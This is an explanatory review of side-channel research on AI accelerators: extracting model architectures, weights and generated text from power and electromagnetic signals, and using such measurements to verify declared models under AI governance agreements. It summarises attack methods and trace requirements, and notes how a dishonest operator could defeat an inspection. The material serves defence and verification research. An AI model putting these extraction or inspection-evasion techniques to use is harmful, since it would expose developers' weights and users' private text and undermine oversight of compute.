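A chip runs a network in steps, each a single operation such as a matrix multiplication. A step usually runs as its own kernel on many cores at once, and the next step can't start until all the cores have finished. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* that a GPU idles briefly between steps, so its power draw drops sharply at each boundary. Within a step, the strength of the signal depends on the kind of operation but, in their measurements, not noticeably on the input values.

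The duration of a step depends on its size, but layers with different dimensions can take equally long. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights, and so does a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs. The duration of the next step can distinguish them. That step is often an activation function, a simple operation on each output, so it should take about twice as long after the layer with 4,096 outputs. The dimensions of successive layers also have to match, because the outputs of one are the inputs of the next, and this rules out many wrong estimates.

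### Reconstructing image networks

Maia and colleagues recorded the magnetic field at a GPU's power cable while the GPU processed one batch of inputs. They knew the size of the inputs but not their content. They had trained their software on readings from 500 other networks running on the same model of GPU. Most of the networks were convolutional, meaning they find patterns in images by passing small filters over them. On a Titan V, an NVIDIA card for workstations, the software matched 96.8% of the readings to the right kind of step in the network's computation.

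That average combines very different results for different types of step. Convolutions take a long time, so they produced about three quarters of the readings, and the software recognized more than 99% of these. It recognized only about half of the readings from the sigmoid, a common activation function. It recovered the whole sequence of steps without an error for 40 of the 64 test networks. Correcting the sequences would have required changing an average of 11.8% of the steps across all 64 networks, or about 31% across the 24 with errors.

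The researchers also estimated the settings of individual convolutional layers, such as filter size, with 96–97% accuracy. They then rebuilt seven well-known networks from their recordings and trained the copies on the original data. The copy of ResNet-101, a network with about 100 layers, classified 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original.

The method worked best when the software had been trained on the same model of GPU. Software trained on one GTX 1080 labelled 94.5% of readings correctly on another. When the training data came only from other GPU models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 94% and was highest for cards closely related to those in the training data. Accuracy fell below 50% when other programs used 45–50% of the GPU. The software could identify a sequence of steps but not whether each step used the previous step's output, so it did not handle networks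 with complicated branches.

### Choosing from a list

Recognizing a known network is easier than reconstructing an unknown one. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for running AI in devices, while it ran one of 15 popular image networks (2.5 to 43 million parameters) on one image at a time. From a single recording, their classifier identified the right network 99% of the time.

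Running time was an important clue. Three versions of the DenseNet network produced very similar patterns, but the larger versions took longer. The researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same device, and assumed that the network was on their list. The method would fail on any other network.

The sensor doesn't have to be near the GPU. In *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) measured power at these ports on a desktop computer with an RTX 2060 Super, a consumer GPU. The ports share a power supply with the GPU, so a sudden increase in the GPU's power draw slightly disturbs the current there. The test covered ten families of image networks, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time.

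At the HDMI port, the classifier identified the family with 87–94% accuracy, depending on the images. Accuracy fell to 68–76% for versions of the network that were missing from the training data. At the USB port, accuracy was 57–71% for known networks and 68–72% for unfamiliar versions. Unfamiliar versions should be harder to identify, so the USB figures are difficult to interpret. Arefin and Serwadda ran no other user programs during the tests and warn that similar simultaneous jobs could weaken the method.

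### Layer by layer on Google's Edge TPU

No list can cover every network a developer might design. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) counts about 5,500 plausible configurations for a single layer. The signal from a layer also depends on the layers before it, because they determine the size of its input. A classifier trained in advance would therefore need examples of about 30 million combinations to cover just the first two layers.

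Kurian and colleagues instead identified one layer at a time, by comparing its electromagnetic signal with those of known layers on the same device. Their target was Google's Edge TPU, a chip for small devices. It can do 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second on about 2 watts, and is much smaller than the TPUs in Google's data centres. An H100 can do about 500 times as many of these operations a second.

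The researchers tested 18 image models with 28 to 242 layers and recovered an average of 99.91% of the operations correctly. They made no errors in 14 of the models, and the errors in the other four were small. In one case, they estimated 963 outputs for a layer that had 965. These results are much more informative than a name from a list, since the method does not require knowing the whole network in advance.

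At about three hours per layer, the attack would take three and a half days on the smallest model and about a month on the largest. The attacker also needs physical access to the device and must be able to run other models on it. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combined the outputs of two earlier layers, and the recordings did not directly show which ones. The researchers assumed that an attacker would guess these connections correctly. The connections contain no weights, so not knowing them matters less to an inspector who only wants the number of parameters.

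### Transformers on a data-centre GPU

Most of this research was on image networks until Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues studied transformers in *Energon* (2025). They used the power and temperature readings that NVIDIA's software gives ordinary users. On a laptop GPU, an image network drew a steady 27.5 watts, with no visible sign of its layers. A translation model's power draw rose in steps as the model wrote a sentence, because each new word gave it more text to process.

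The main tests used an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded eight published language models, the largest with about three billion parameters, for two minutes at a time. Their classifier identified a model's family, out of four, with an average accuracy of 89%. Average accuracy was 85% for eight image transformers.

The paper also reports 100% accuracy in finding the number of layers or attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention step) in published models, but these tests had few possible answers. One classifier chose between four versions of Google's T5 model with different numbers of heads, and another chose between two Meta models with different numbers of layers. In a further test with nine custom models, the classifiers found the number of heads every time and the number of layers at least 96% of the time. Their training data included recordings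 of all nine models, so the test does not show whether they could recognize a model with 20 layers after training only on models with 12 and 24.

The readings were too slow to show individual layers, so the classifiers identified each model by the chip's overall power draw and temperature. These also depend on how busy the chip is, so a classifier trained on a model under one load could misidentify it under another.

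The five studies compare as follows:

| Study | Chip | Signal | What the researchers knew beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V, a workstation GPU | Magnetic field at the power cable | Possible kinds of layer and the input size | Full sequence of steps for 40 of 64 networks |
| Horváth and colleagues | Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer | Electromagnetic emissions | A list of 15 networks | Right network 99% of the time |
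| Arefin and Serwadda | RTX 2060 Super, a desktop GPU | Power at the HDMI or USB port | A list of ten families | Right family 87–94% of the time (HDMI) or 57–71% (USB) |
| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU, a chip for small devices | Electromagnetic emissions | Possible kinds and sizes of layer | 99.91% of operations correct on average |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40, a data-centre GPU | The GPU's own power and temperature readings | Eight language models in four families | Right family 89% of the time |

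Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2026 paper by Xiao and colleagues on recovering architectures from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at long range. Other researchers now treat the architecture as known and study the weights. *Kraken* (2026) describes an attack on an open language model that a developer has adapted, and assumes that the attacker has already identified the original model. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for the Edge TPU and also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture.

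### What changes in a data centre

Researchers had studied other data-centre chips before the A40. Kurian and colleagues list a 2020 study that recovered the order of a network's layers, but not their sizes, on an NVIDIA K40, an older server GPU. Arefin and Serwadda describe earlier work with power readings from a P100 and several cloud GPUs. None of these descriptions mentions a large language model spread over several chips, which an inspector would often find.

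Gargiulo and Kulp used more realistic hardware (an H200) and larger models (4 to 21 billion parameters), but did not try to tell one model from another. They have published their recordings, so other researchers could test whether the models are distinguishable.

One obstacle is that the chip's power sensor updates too slowly to show individual layers. At the 4.8 milliseconds per token calculated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, a model with 32 layers would spend about 0.15 milliseconds on each. The sensor updates every 100 milliseconds, enough time for the chip to run more than 600 layers. An external probe can be much faster. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the signal from AI workloads below about 20,000 cycles per second, and the layers in this example would repeat within that range, about 6,700 times a second. An external probe might therefore detect individual layers,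 but the experiment did not test this.

#### Batches and software

Grouping requests from many users into batches does not necessarily hide the layers. Maia and colleagues found that larger batches made the signal stronger because they kept more of the GPU's cores busy. Once every core was in use, increasing the batch size further only made each step longer. Without knowing the batch size, they could recover the order of the steps but not the sizes of the layers. On a busy server, the batch size can change from moment to moment, which changes how long every layer takes.

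The software also affects the signal. Horváth and colleagues used an NVIDIA program that merges some layers and chooses the fastest kernels available for the device. Two operators could therefore run the same architecture as different sequences of kernels. Maia and colleagues expect their method to fail on unusual software missing from its training data. Large AI developers often write their own kernels, so an inspector could not rely on recordings of standard programs.

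*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of side-channel attacks, describes similar difficulties. Varying input sizes, mixed number formats and hardware scheduling all add noise. The survey also notes that new types of AI chip reach the market before researchers understand what information the chips leak.

#### Many users on one chip

Cloud providers can divide some NVIDIA GPUs into partitions for different customers. Each partition has its own cores and memory, but the power and temperature sensors cover the whole chip. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an access test on a partitioned A100 in which a program confined to one small partition could read the power draw of the entire card.

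An inspector with such readings would see all the customers' jobs added together. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this by running other jobs on the A40 at the same time as a language model. With one large matrix multiplication in the background, they still identified the model's family 89% of the time, and accuracy fell only slightly with up to four jobs in total. But the unknown model still came from the same short list, and they chose the background jobs themselves, whereas a commercial server could run a much less predictable mixture.

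When the researchers reported the leak to NVIDIA, the company said telemetry should be disabled in more sensitive settings, including partitioned GPUs. An inspector then could not get those readings either, unless the operator made an exception.

#### Models split across chips

Operators spread large models over several chips, and the signal from one chip depends on how they divide the work. If an operator runs the 80-layer model from the beginning of this section on eight chips and puts ten layers on each, a recording from one chip shows only ten layers. If the operator instead divides every layer into eight parts, the recording shows all 80 layers, but each looks much smaller than it is. Either way, each chip holds about 8 billion of the 64 billion parameters.

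The inspector would need recordings from all eight chips or a reliable account of how the operator had divided the model. Communication between the chips could help, since they have to exchange results at particular points in the calculation. But the five studies in the table did not test this, and the inspector could mistake the pauses added by these exchanges for boundaries between layers.

A mixture-of-experts model would be harder to measure, because the amount of arithmetic per token indicates how many parameters the model uses for that token, but not how many it has in total. Training compute depends more on the number in use than on the total, which determines how much memory the model needs.

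### Checking a declared architecture

An inspector would have several advantages over the attackers in these studies. Attackers often need to know the possible architectures, study an identical chip and record the target while little else is running. An inspector with legal authority could ask the operator to declare the architecture, run the model alone on a chosen chip and process inputs of a known size. The inspector could also run a trusted model with the declared architecture on the same chip and compare the two recordings, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown model.

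Known inputs would also remove some ambiguities. The layers of a transformer are so similar that 80 in a row could come from one pass through an 80-layer model or two passes through a 40-layer model. An inspector who knows how many tokens the model processed can work out the number of passes.

A mismatch with the declared architecture would justify further questions, but a match would show only that the declaration was plausible. Kimpson and colleagues point out that different workloads can produce identical power traces, and that earlier studies recovered architectures when nobody was trying to mislead the observer. Maia and colleagues found that even a few unnecessary operations could spoil their reconstruction, although their software still recognized each operation. An operator could also run the declared model during the test and a different one afterwards, so the inspector would need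 a way to link the test to the chip's everyday work.

WAVE's check of an operator's claim about model size is the closest existing test, but it depends on counters and software that the operator controls. An external sensor would avoid that dependence. Maia and colleagues mention hardware monitoring as a possible benefit of their work, and Arefin and Serwadda suggest using port measurements to detect malware, but neither team tested whether a declared architecture was accurate.

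Researchers would need to test models that differ only slightly from the declared one to find out whether the method works for oversight. Most published results from lists do not test this. A classifier that can distinguish T5 models with 12 and 24 layers might still accept a 90-layer model that an operator had declared as having 80. By the formula above, that declaration would understate the parameter count by 11%. Researchers would also need to measure how often an honest declaration failed the test because of a new software version or a hot chip.

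All five studies recorded models during inference. Maia and colleagues suggest their method could be extended to training, where the same steps repeat many times and would give the observer more examples, but did not test this. An inspector could instead check the finished model during inference, since it normally has the same architecture as the model in training.

Training compute is estimated from a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, and even a perfect check of the architecture would give an inspector only the parameter count. Horváth and colleagues gave each network several sets of random weights and found that this barely changed the recordings. A model trained on ten trillion tokens could therefore look the same from outside as one with the same architecture trained on one trillion, though its training took ten times as much computation. The inspector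 would still need training records or measurements from the training run itself to determine the number of tokens.

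## Recovering weights and text from electromagnetic signals

A developer that let an inspector put sensors near its chips would worry most about exposing its model's weights and its users' text. Researchers have recovered thousands of weights from small NVIDIA computers, ranked guesses for a few of a language model's weights using signals measured a metre away, and identified words that a model was generating on a Raspberry Pi. None of these experiments used a data-centre accelerator, and the largest recovered less than 1% of the model's weights.

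### How measurements rank guesses

The signal from a multiplication depends slightly on the numbers involved. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by inputs that an attacker knows. The attacker can list the possible values of the weight, work out the result each would give, and predict how strong the signal would be. A common assumption is that the signal grows with the number of 1s in the binary result.

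For example, suppose the weight is either 3 or 5 and the inputs are 3, 5 and 7. A weight of 3 gives 9, 15 and 21, which contain two, four and three 1s in binary. A weight of 5 gives 15, 25 and 35, which contain four, three and three 1s. If the signal is weak for the first input, strong for the second and in between for the third, the weight is probably 3.

Noise would hide this pattern in practice, so the attacker records many traces with different inputs. For each possible weight, the attacker calculates the correlation between the predicted and measured signals, then ranks the possible weights from highest to lowest correlation. With n traces, the correlation for an unrelated guess varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. If the true weight has a correlation of 0.01, this chance variation is as large as the correlation with 10,000 traces but ten times smaller with a million.

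Parallel hardware reduces the correlation. If m circuits contribute equally and independently to a signal, the correlation with any one of them is at most 1/√m. The number of traces needed scales as one over the correlation squared, so it grows in proportion to m. A sensor that picks up 1,000 such circuits needs about 1,000 times as many traces as one that picks up only one. GPUs also change their clock speed and the order in which they run groups of operations, so a given multiplication happens at slightly different moments in different traces.

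A simple chip is a much easier target. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one 32-bit weight exactly from a microcontroller, a small processor used in devices such as appliances. The chip ran at about 7 MHz and carried out each multiplication as a series of simple instructions. They succeeded 99% of the time with 171 recordings and every time with 263 or more. However, they chose the inputs and had already made 50,000 recordings with known weights on the same board.

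### Weights from small NVIDIA computers

The team that identified image networks on a Jetson Nano also recovered weights from EfficientNet-B0, an image network with about 5.3 million parameters, running on the same type of device at 16-bit precision. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) reported this as the first recovery of a neural network's weights from a GPU by physical measurement. The Jetson Nano's GPU has one streaming multiprocessor, the main processing unit in an Nvidia GPU, while an H100 has 132.

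The paper lists 9,564 recovered parameters from the network's first two layers. Recovering them took up to 20 million traces, which the researchers recorded over ten days and then aligned in one or two days. The analysis took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, one machine would take about 40 days to analyze all of them, though several machines could share the work.

Horvath and colleagues also attacked a newer device, the Jetson Orin Nano, whose GPU has eight cores. They recovered 316 parameters from the first layer of the same network, this time with 8-bit weights. Recording the traces took one day. Recovering a weight took about 300,000 traces on average, and up to 3 million for the most difficult weights. In the next layer, each intermediate result depended on four weights at once, giving about 4.3 billion combinations to test, which was too many for the team's computers.

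Processing more images together offered little protection. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images at a time instead of one, 500,000 traces were still enough. A small GPU can only do a limited amount of work at once, so a larger batch mostly makes it run longer.

The attacker must know the network's architecture and inputs, be able to open the device, and have an identical one to practise on. To recover 8-bit weights, the attacker must also choose the inputs. The target networks had random weights, so the experiment did not produce a working copy of a trained model. Horvath and colleagues say that recovering a whole network was beyond their computing resources, but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

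In that experiment, the networks ran on the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large AI models mostly use the tensor cores, which do many multiplications in one instruction and so produce a noisier signal. In *Kraken*, published in March 2026, several of the same researchers recovered weights from tensor cores for the first time. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network running on an Orin Nano.

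*Kraken* partly overcame the noise by exploiting the way a GPU multiplies the same weight by many inputs. It predicted the combined signal from a group of multiplications that shared a weight, rather than the signal from a single multiplication. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. It contrasts this with millions in the earlier attack, but that attack's average on the Orin Nano was also about 300,000. The improvement is clearer in the type of hardware attacked than in the number of traces.

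The researchers again chose the inputs so that each result depended on one unknown weight. This would not work on a language model, which converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so an attacker can choose the text but not the individual numbers.

### Measuring from a metre away

In both Jetson attacks, the sensor was within the near field, the region close to a source where the electromagnetic field changes sharply over short distances. A sensor there can pick up one part of a chip more strongly than the rest. Further away, in the far field, the signal spreads out as a radio wave. It is weaker, and signals from different parts of the chip are harder to separate. A common formula for the boundary between the two regions is:

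R = 2D² / λ

D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 centimetres across and a wavelength of 12 centimetres, the boundary R is about 1 centimetre. But other parts of a graphics card can also radiate. If the source were 30 centimetres long, about the length of a whole card, R would be 1.5 metres.

The second target in *Kraken* was Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about 1.2 billion parameters, running on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. The researchers recorded 2 million traces from one metre away, through glass. They tried to identify one weight in each of three attention matrices in the model's first layer, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. They ranked the 5,106 possible values for each weight, and the true values came first, fifth and twelfth.

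A random ranking would put a given weight in the top 12 only once in about 425 attempts, so the signal almost certainly contained information about the weights. But the paper presents the three weights as examples and gives no success rate for a larger sample. Only one of them was ranked first, so an attacker who took the top value each time would have got the other two wrong. Without the seven known weights, an attacker could have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for each weight. The researchers conclude that exploiting the distant signal is "not yet practical".

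Less detailed information, such as a model's architecture, is easier to obtain from a distance. ModelSpy, another 2026 attack, recovered architectures from up to six metres away, according to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026).

The RTX 4090's signal also showed how many tokens the model generated, because each new token requires another forward pass. Counting passes could help an inspector get the token count needed to spot unexplained energy use, but the inspector would also need to know the batch size, because one pass produces a token for every request in the batch. In the recordings with 32 requests at once, five visible passes would correspond to 160 tokens. *Kraken* found that larger batches lengthened each pass, but not in proportion to their size.

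### Words and prompts from a Raspberry Pi

The text an open model processes may be private even though its weights are public. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tried to recover text from Llama 3.2 1B running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The model ran on the computer's central processor (CPU), not a GPU or other accelerator.

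A language model ends each forward pass by scoring how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The researchers used a sensor close to the chip to record the processor's electromagnetic signal during this step. They collected 2,415 traces for each of 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". A classifier trained on most of these traces identified the word in the rest with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing. With only 100 training traces per word, accuracy was 66.1%.

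This classifier always chooses one of its 50 words, even when the model writes a word outside that set. To cover the whole vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second system to estimate the model's hidden state, the list of 2,048 numbers from which the model calculates a score for each token. They then used the public weights to calculate the scores from this estimate. On the 50 training words, the correct token had the highest score 94.3% of the time.

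The results were much weaker for 25 words that were not in the training data. The correct token had a median rank of 54 and was in the top 100 in 67% of cases, but never in the top five. An attacker would therefore get only a long list of possible words, though the list can still reveal the subject. In an earlier version of the system, the highest-ranked guesses for the unfamiliar word "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient".

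The hidden state also contains information about the prompt. The researchers trained another model on about 2.5 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, which they could generate in software without taking any measurements. They then used this model to reconstruct prompts from the electromagnetic recordings. It recovered the prompt's keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests, and the reconstructions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.82 out of a maximum of 1.

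These figures do not show that the method could reconstruct an ordinary conversation. Every prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by one keyword, and only the keyword changed. The keyword was also the word the model was about to write, which the earlier tests had already shown how to recover. Recovering the instruction's meaning was still a real result, because the reconstruction model had not been trained on its exact wording.

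The test conditions also made the attack easier. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock speed and used a software signal to mark the relevant part of each recording, though they do not expect a real attacker to have that signal. They did not test the method on recordings from a different session. They leave GPUs to future work, and expect GPUs' higher clock speeds and parallel processing to make the attack harder.

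### From a few weights to a whole model

A cryptographic key is a much smaller secret than a model. A common type of key has 128 bits, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion. Mohammadi and colleagues add that, unlike a key, a model can leak very differently from one layer to the next. The weight-recovery experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Chip | Result | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
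| Fillo and colleagues | Microcontroller | 1 of 67 weights | 171 for 99% success |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano | 9,564 of about 5.3 million parameters | Up to 20 million |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 of about 5.3 million parameters | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken*, close to the chip | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights in the first of two layers | 100,000–300,000 on average |
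| *Kraken*, at one metre | RTX 4090 | Rankings for 3 of about 1.2 billion weights | 2 million |

The analysis time for these attacks grows in proportion to the number of weights. At six minutes per weight, analysing a 70-billion-parameter model would take one machine about 800,000 years, or 10,000 machines about 80 years. Better methods could shorten this considerably, since the analysis time also depends on the number of traces.

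In *SoK*, a review of earlier attacks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) found that most studies had recovered only a single filter of nine weights. To see how accurate a full copy would have to be, they added random errors to the weights of trained image networks. MobileNet stayed above about 78% accuracy only if the altered weights had a correlation above 0.9994 with the originals. The best extraction methods at the time reached about 0.9975. DenseNet-121 needed only about 0.997 to stay above 80%.

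Errors also spread from layer to layer, because the attacker uses the weights recovered so far to calculate the inputs to the next layer. In MobileNet, each result in the second layer depends on 27 values from the first. If their errors are independent, the error in the result is about five times as large as the error in each value (√27 ≈ 5.2). Recovering every weight exactly would avoid the problem, but a single undetected mistake could affect everything after it.

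#### Fine-tuned additions

An attacker would have to recover far fewer weights if the developer had fine-tuned an open model with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the model. *Kraken* points out that the attacker could download the original model and would only have to recover the addition. For a d × d matrix, LoRA trains two narrow matrices (d × r and r × d) with 2dr weights in total instead of d². If d is 8,192 and r is 16, this is about 262,000 weights instead of 67 million.

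A LoRA addition can still be large. In a model with 80 layers, adapting the four attention matrices in each layer would take about 84 million weights, almost 9,000 times as many as the Jetson Nano attack recovered. At six minutes per weight, 1,000 machines would need about a year to analyse them. A developer can also merge the addition into the original weights before running the model, so the narrow matrices no longer appear as separate calculations. The three weights the researchers ranked from a metre away belonged to the original Llama model, so nobody has shown that the attack works on a LoRA addition.

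### Data-centre chips

The experiments suggest that the signal from a GPU's tensor cores depends on a model's weights. Data-centre GPUs also have tensor cores, so their signals very probably depend on the weights too. This is consistent with the finding that the energy an A100 uses per operation varies with the values it multiplies.

But the experiments do not show that anyone can recover a weight, a word or a prompt from a data-centre chip. Horvath and colleagues expect that their attack could be extended to larger GPUs, at a higher cost and with more measuring equipment, but they did not try it. If all 132 cores of an H100 contributed equally and independently to the signal, an attack that needed 20 million traces on the Jetson Nano's single core would need about 2.6 billion. Recording them would take more than three and a half years at the speed of the original experiment. This estimate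 is rough because a sensor close to the chip might isolate a few cores and a faster chip could produce traces more quickly, but signals from other chips in the same server would add noise.

Recovering text from an H100 would also be harder than from the Raspberry Pi. The final scoring step took the Raspberry Pi about 22.5 milliseconds. An H100 reading the same weights at 16-bit precision would need only about 0.16 milliseconds, leaving much less time to measure. A busy server also calculates the next token for many users at once, so one recording would mix their texts. Researchers have not tested whether an attacker could separate them.

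Counting forward passes is more plausible than recovering weights or text. An H100 that takes 4.8 milliseconds per token makes about 200 passes a second, which is slow enough to measure with the kind of external current probe that researchers have used on an H200. They used the probe to classify workloads and did not test whether it could count tokens.

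## Inspecting without exposing secrets

A sensor precise enough to check a model in detail may also help someone steal it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a general "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state that reveals enough to show it is keeping an agreement may become less secure. For AI chips, this tradeoff is mildest in the simplest checks. Researchers have recognized training from one reading a second, whereas studies of how individual weights leak took billions of readings a second. But slow readings can still reveal a model's architecture, and some defences against theft could weaken an inspector's evidence.

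### How fast a sensor has to be

Published sampling rates differ by a factor of five billion. The two fastest in the table below come from tests of defences against weight theft. Kurian and colleagues ran one on Google's Edge TPU, and *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) reports the other, run on a microcontroller.

| Study | Chip | Readings per second | What the researchers looked for |
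|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVIDIA GPU models | 1 | Whether the chip was training |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40 | 7 | Which known language model was running |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | H200 | 38,000 to 9.8 million | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU | 1.25 billion | Whether the signal depended on the data |
| Ding and colleagues | Microcontroller | 5 billion | How strongly the signal depended on each weight |

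The microcontroller ran at 168 MHz and could do one multiplication and addition per clock tick, and the sensor took about 30 readings per tick. At 38,000 readings a second, it would take one reading every 4,400 ticks. An accelerator does thousands of multiplications in a single tick, so each reading from a slow sensor would combine far more multiplications than on the microcontroller.

The device needs a filter that removes fast changes before it takes a reading, because a low sampling rate alone doesn't hide them. If each reading is a very brief snapshot, an observer can combine snapshots from many repetitions of the same calculation and rebuild the fast signal. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at the full rate and reduced the rate afterwards, but an operator would want the filter in the device's circuit, where the operator's own engineers could check it.

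Such a filter would remove little information the inspector needs. In the H200 recordings, at least 98% of the signal from AI work was below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200. This suggests that a limit well under 38,000 readings a second, the lowest rate tested, would work. But a very strict limit would help a dishonest operator. The extra rule that caught the hardest disguise to detect depends on events lasting a few hundredths of a second, which a one-second average would blur.

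### What slow readings still reveal

Rahman and Tajdari describe their telemetry as privacy-preserving because it gives no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters (design choices such as the number of layers). They infer this from the kind of signal they collect, rather than from trying to extract secrets from the readings.

Telemetry from a single chip carries too little data to leak a large model's weights quickly. Nine signals, each read once a second at two bytes per reading, produce about 1.6 megabytes a day, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes. Even if every bit of telemetry carried new information about the weights, one chip would take almost 250 years to reveal them all, though 10,000 chips running copies of the model would take only nine days. That assumption overstates the leak, because real readings mostly reflect the workload, the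 temperature and the clock speed.

A model's architecture is a much smaller secret, since the number and width of its layers fit into a few bytes. Chaudhuri and colleagues told known language models apart using only two of the nine signals, power and temperature. Telemetry gives no direct access to hyperparameters, but an observer can sometimes infer them from it.

Slowing the readings from seven per second to one would probably not prevent this, because the classifiers relied on overall power and temperature, which slower readings would still show. Nobody appears to have tested slower readings, though. The nine signals also include memory use, which can indicate a model's size, and they show when a company's chips are busy or idle, which a competitor might also find useful.

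Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with a leaked architecture. They built substitutes for two of Google's image models and altered images to fool the substitutes. The same images fooled the originals 83–99% of the time. The paper gives no success rate for substitutes with the wrong architecture, so it is unclear how much the leak helped.

One proposal is to let only administrators read the power and temperature sensors. This would stop one cloud customer from using them to spy on another, and a cloud provider acting as inspector could still read them. It would not protect an operator from the inspector.

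### Limiting what the inspector learns

Baker and colleagues worry that an inspector could build hidden functions for espionage or sabotage into its sensors. They propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design and use the same devices everywhere. The operator could oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. It could also keep the devices off the internet, so that they cannot send data to the inspector or receive a command sent to many of them at once.

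Random checks work well against widespread tampering. If the inspector has altered 1% of 10,000 devices, an operator that takes 300 apart has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. The chance falls to 26% if the inspector has altered only ten. A few altered devices could be enough to steal a model, because every copy has the same weights. The operator therefore also needs to scan every device and control what data leaves the site.

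#### Analysis behind closed doors

The inspector may still need detailed recordings to reach a conclusion. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing them on site or on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspector would supply and run the computers so it could trust the results. The operator would control the surrounding room, supervise the work, block radio signals and make sure nobody left with a storage device. The cluster could take in large amounts of data but release only a small, agreed amount.

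The output might be a single verdict, such as "pass" or "fail", which carries only one bit of information. An inspector who chooses the questions could learn more by asking several, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one architecture from 1,024. The software could therefore restrict the tests, for example by letting the inspector run a model without reading individual weights. The operator could also ask to see the tests in advance, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would make cheating easier.

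In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to postpone disclosure. Their devices would compute hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator could not substitute other data, because its hash would be different. The design uses passive optical splitters and needs no processor that both sides trust. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

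This proposal covers network traffic, but the same idea could work for power recordings. The operator would keep the recordings, give the inspector hashes of them, and reveal selected periods only to the trusted cluster. The inspector would still need to know that the sensor had recorded the right chip.

These arrangements do not yet exist on the scale a treaty would need. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today, but expect that they could be after about five years of serious effort. Their plan combines special-purpose hardware in data centres with a separate, jointly verified data centre for confidential analysis.

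### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker and colleagues take several of these safeguards from nuclear arms control, where representatives of the inspected side accompany inspectors throughout their visits. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency read the logs of their measuring devices on site, under the facility owner's supervision. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres, because sending the logs remotely could create security problems. They would also follow the agency's practice of letting the owner examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorized functions.

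Scher and Thiergart borrow another method from START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Both sides would monitor the entrances and exits of a data centre to make sure nobody removed chips. Fences and cameras would probably be enough, and inspectors would not need to look at the computations inside.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker for the contents of the computers. The two superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, and Baker and colleagues argue that states could similarly declare where their AI chips are. Declarations of how the chips are used would be more sensitive because they would include weights and algorithms. A rival that obtained a model's weights could run the model, which makes disclosing them riskier than disclosing a missile's location.

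### Defences against side channels and their costs

Developers can also make the signals less informative. The simplest defence is shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. Distance alone may not be enough, since the signal *Kraken* measured from a metre away still depended on the model's weights. No published study appears to have measured the cost of shielding a large AI data centre against such attacks.

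#### Masking and shuffling

Masking uses a random number to split each secret value into parts. Suppose a chip has to multiply a secret weight of 7 by an input of 5. It could draw the random number 100 and split the weight into 100 and −93. It would then multiply each part by 5 and add the results, 500 and −465, to get 35. The chip draws a new random number each time, so an attacker who measures one of the multiplications learns little about the weight.

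Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, and activation functions are even harder to mask. One common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. If 35 is split into 500 and −465, applying the function to each part separately gives 500 and 0, which add up to 500 instead of 35. The chip needs extra steps to get the right answer without combining the parts.

Shuffling randomizes the order of operations. If a multiplication happens at the expected moment only a fraction q of the time, an attacker needs about 1/q² times as many recordings. Spreading the multiplication evenly over ten possible moments therefore multiplies the number of recordings needed by about 100.

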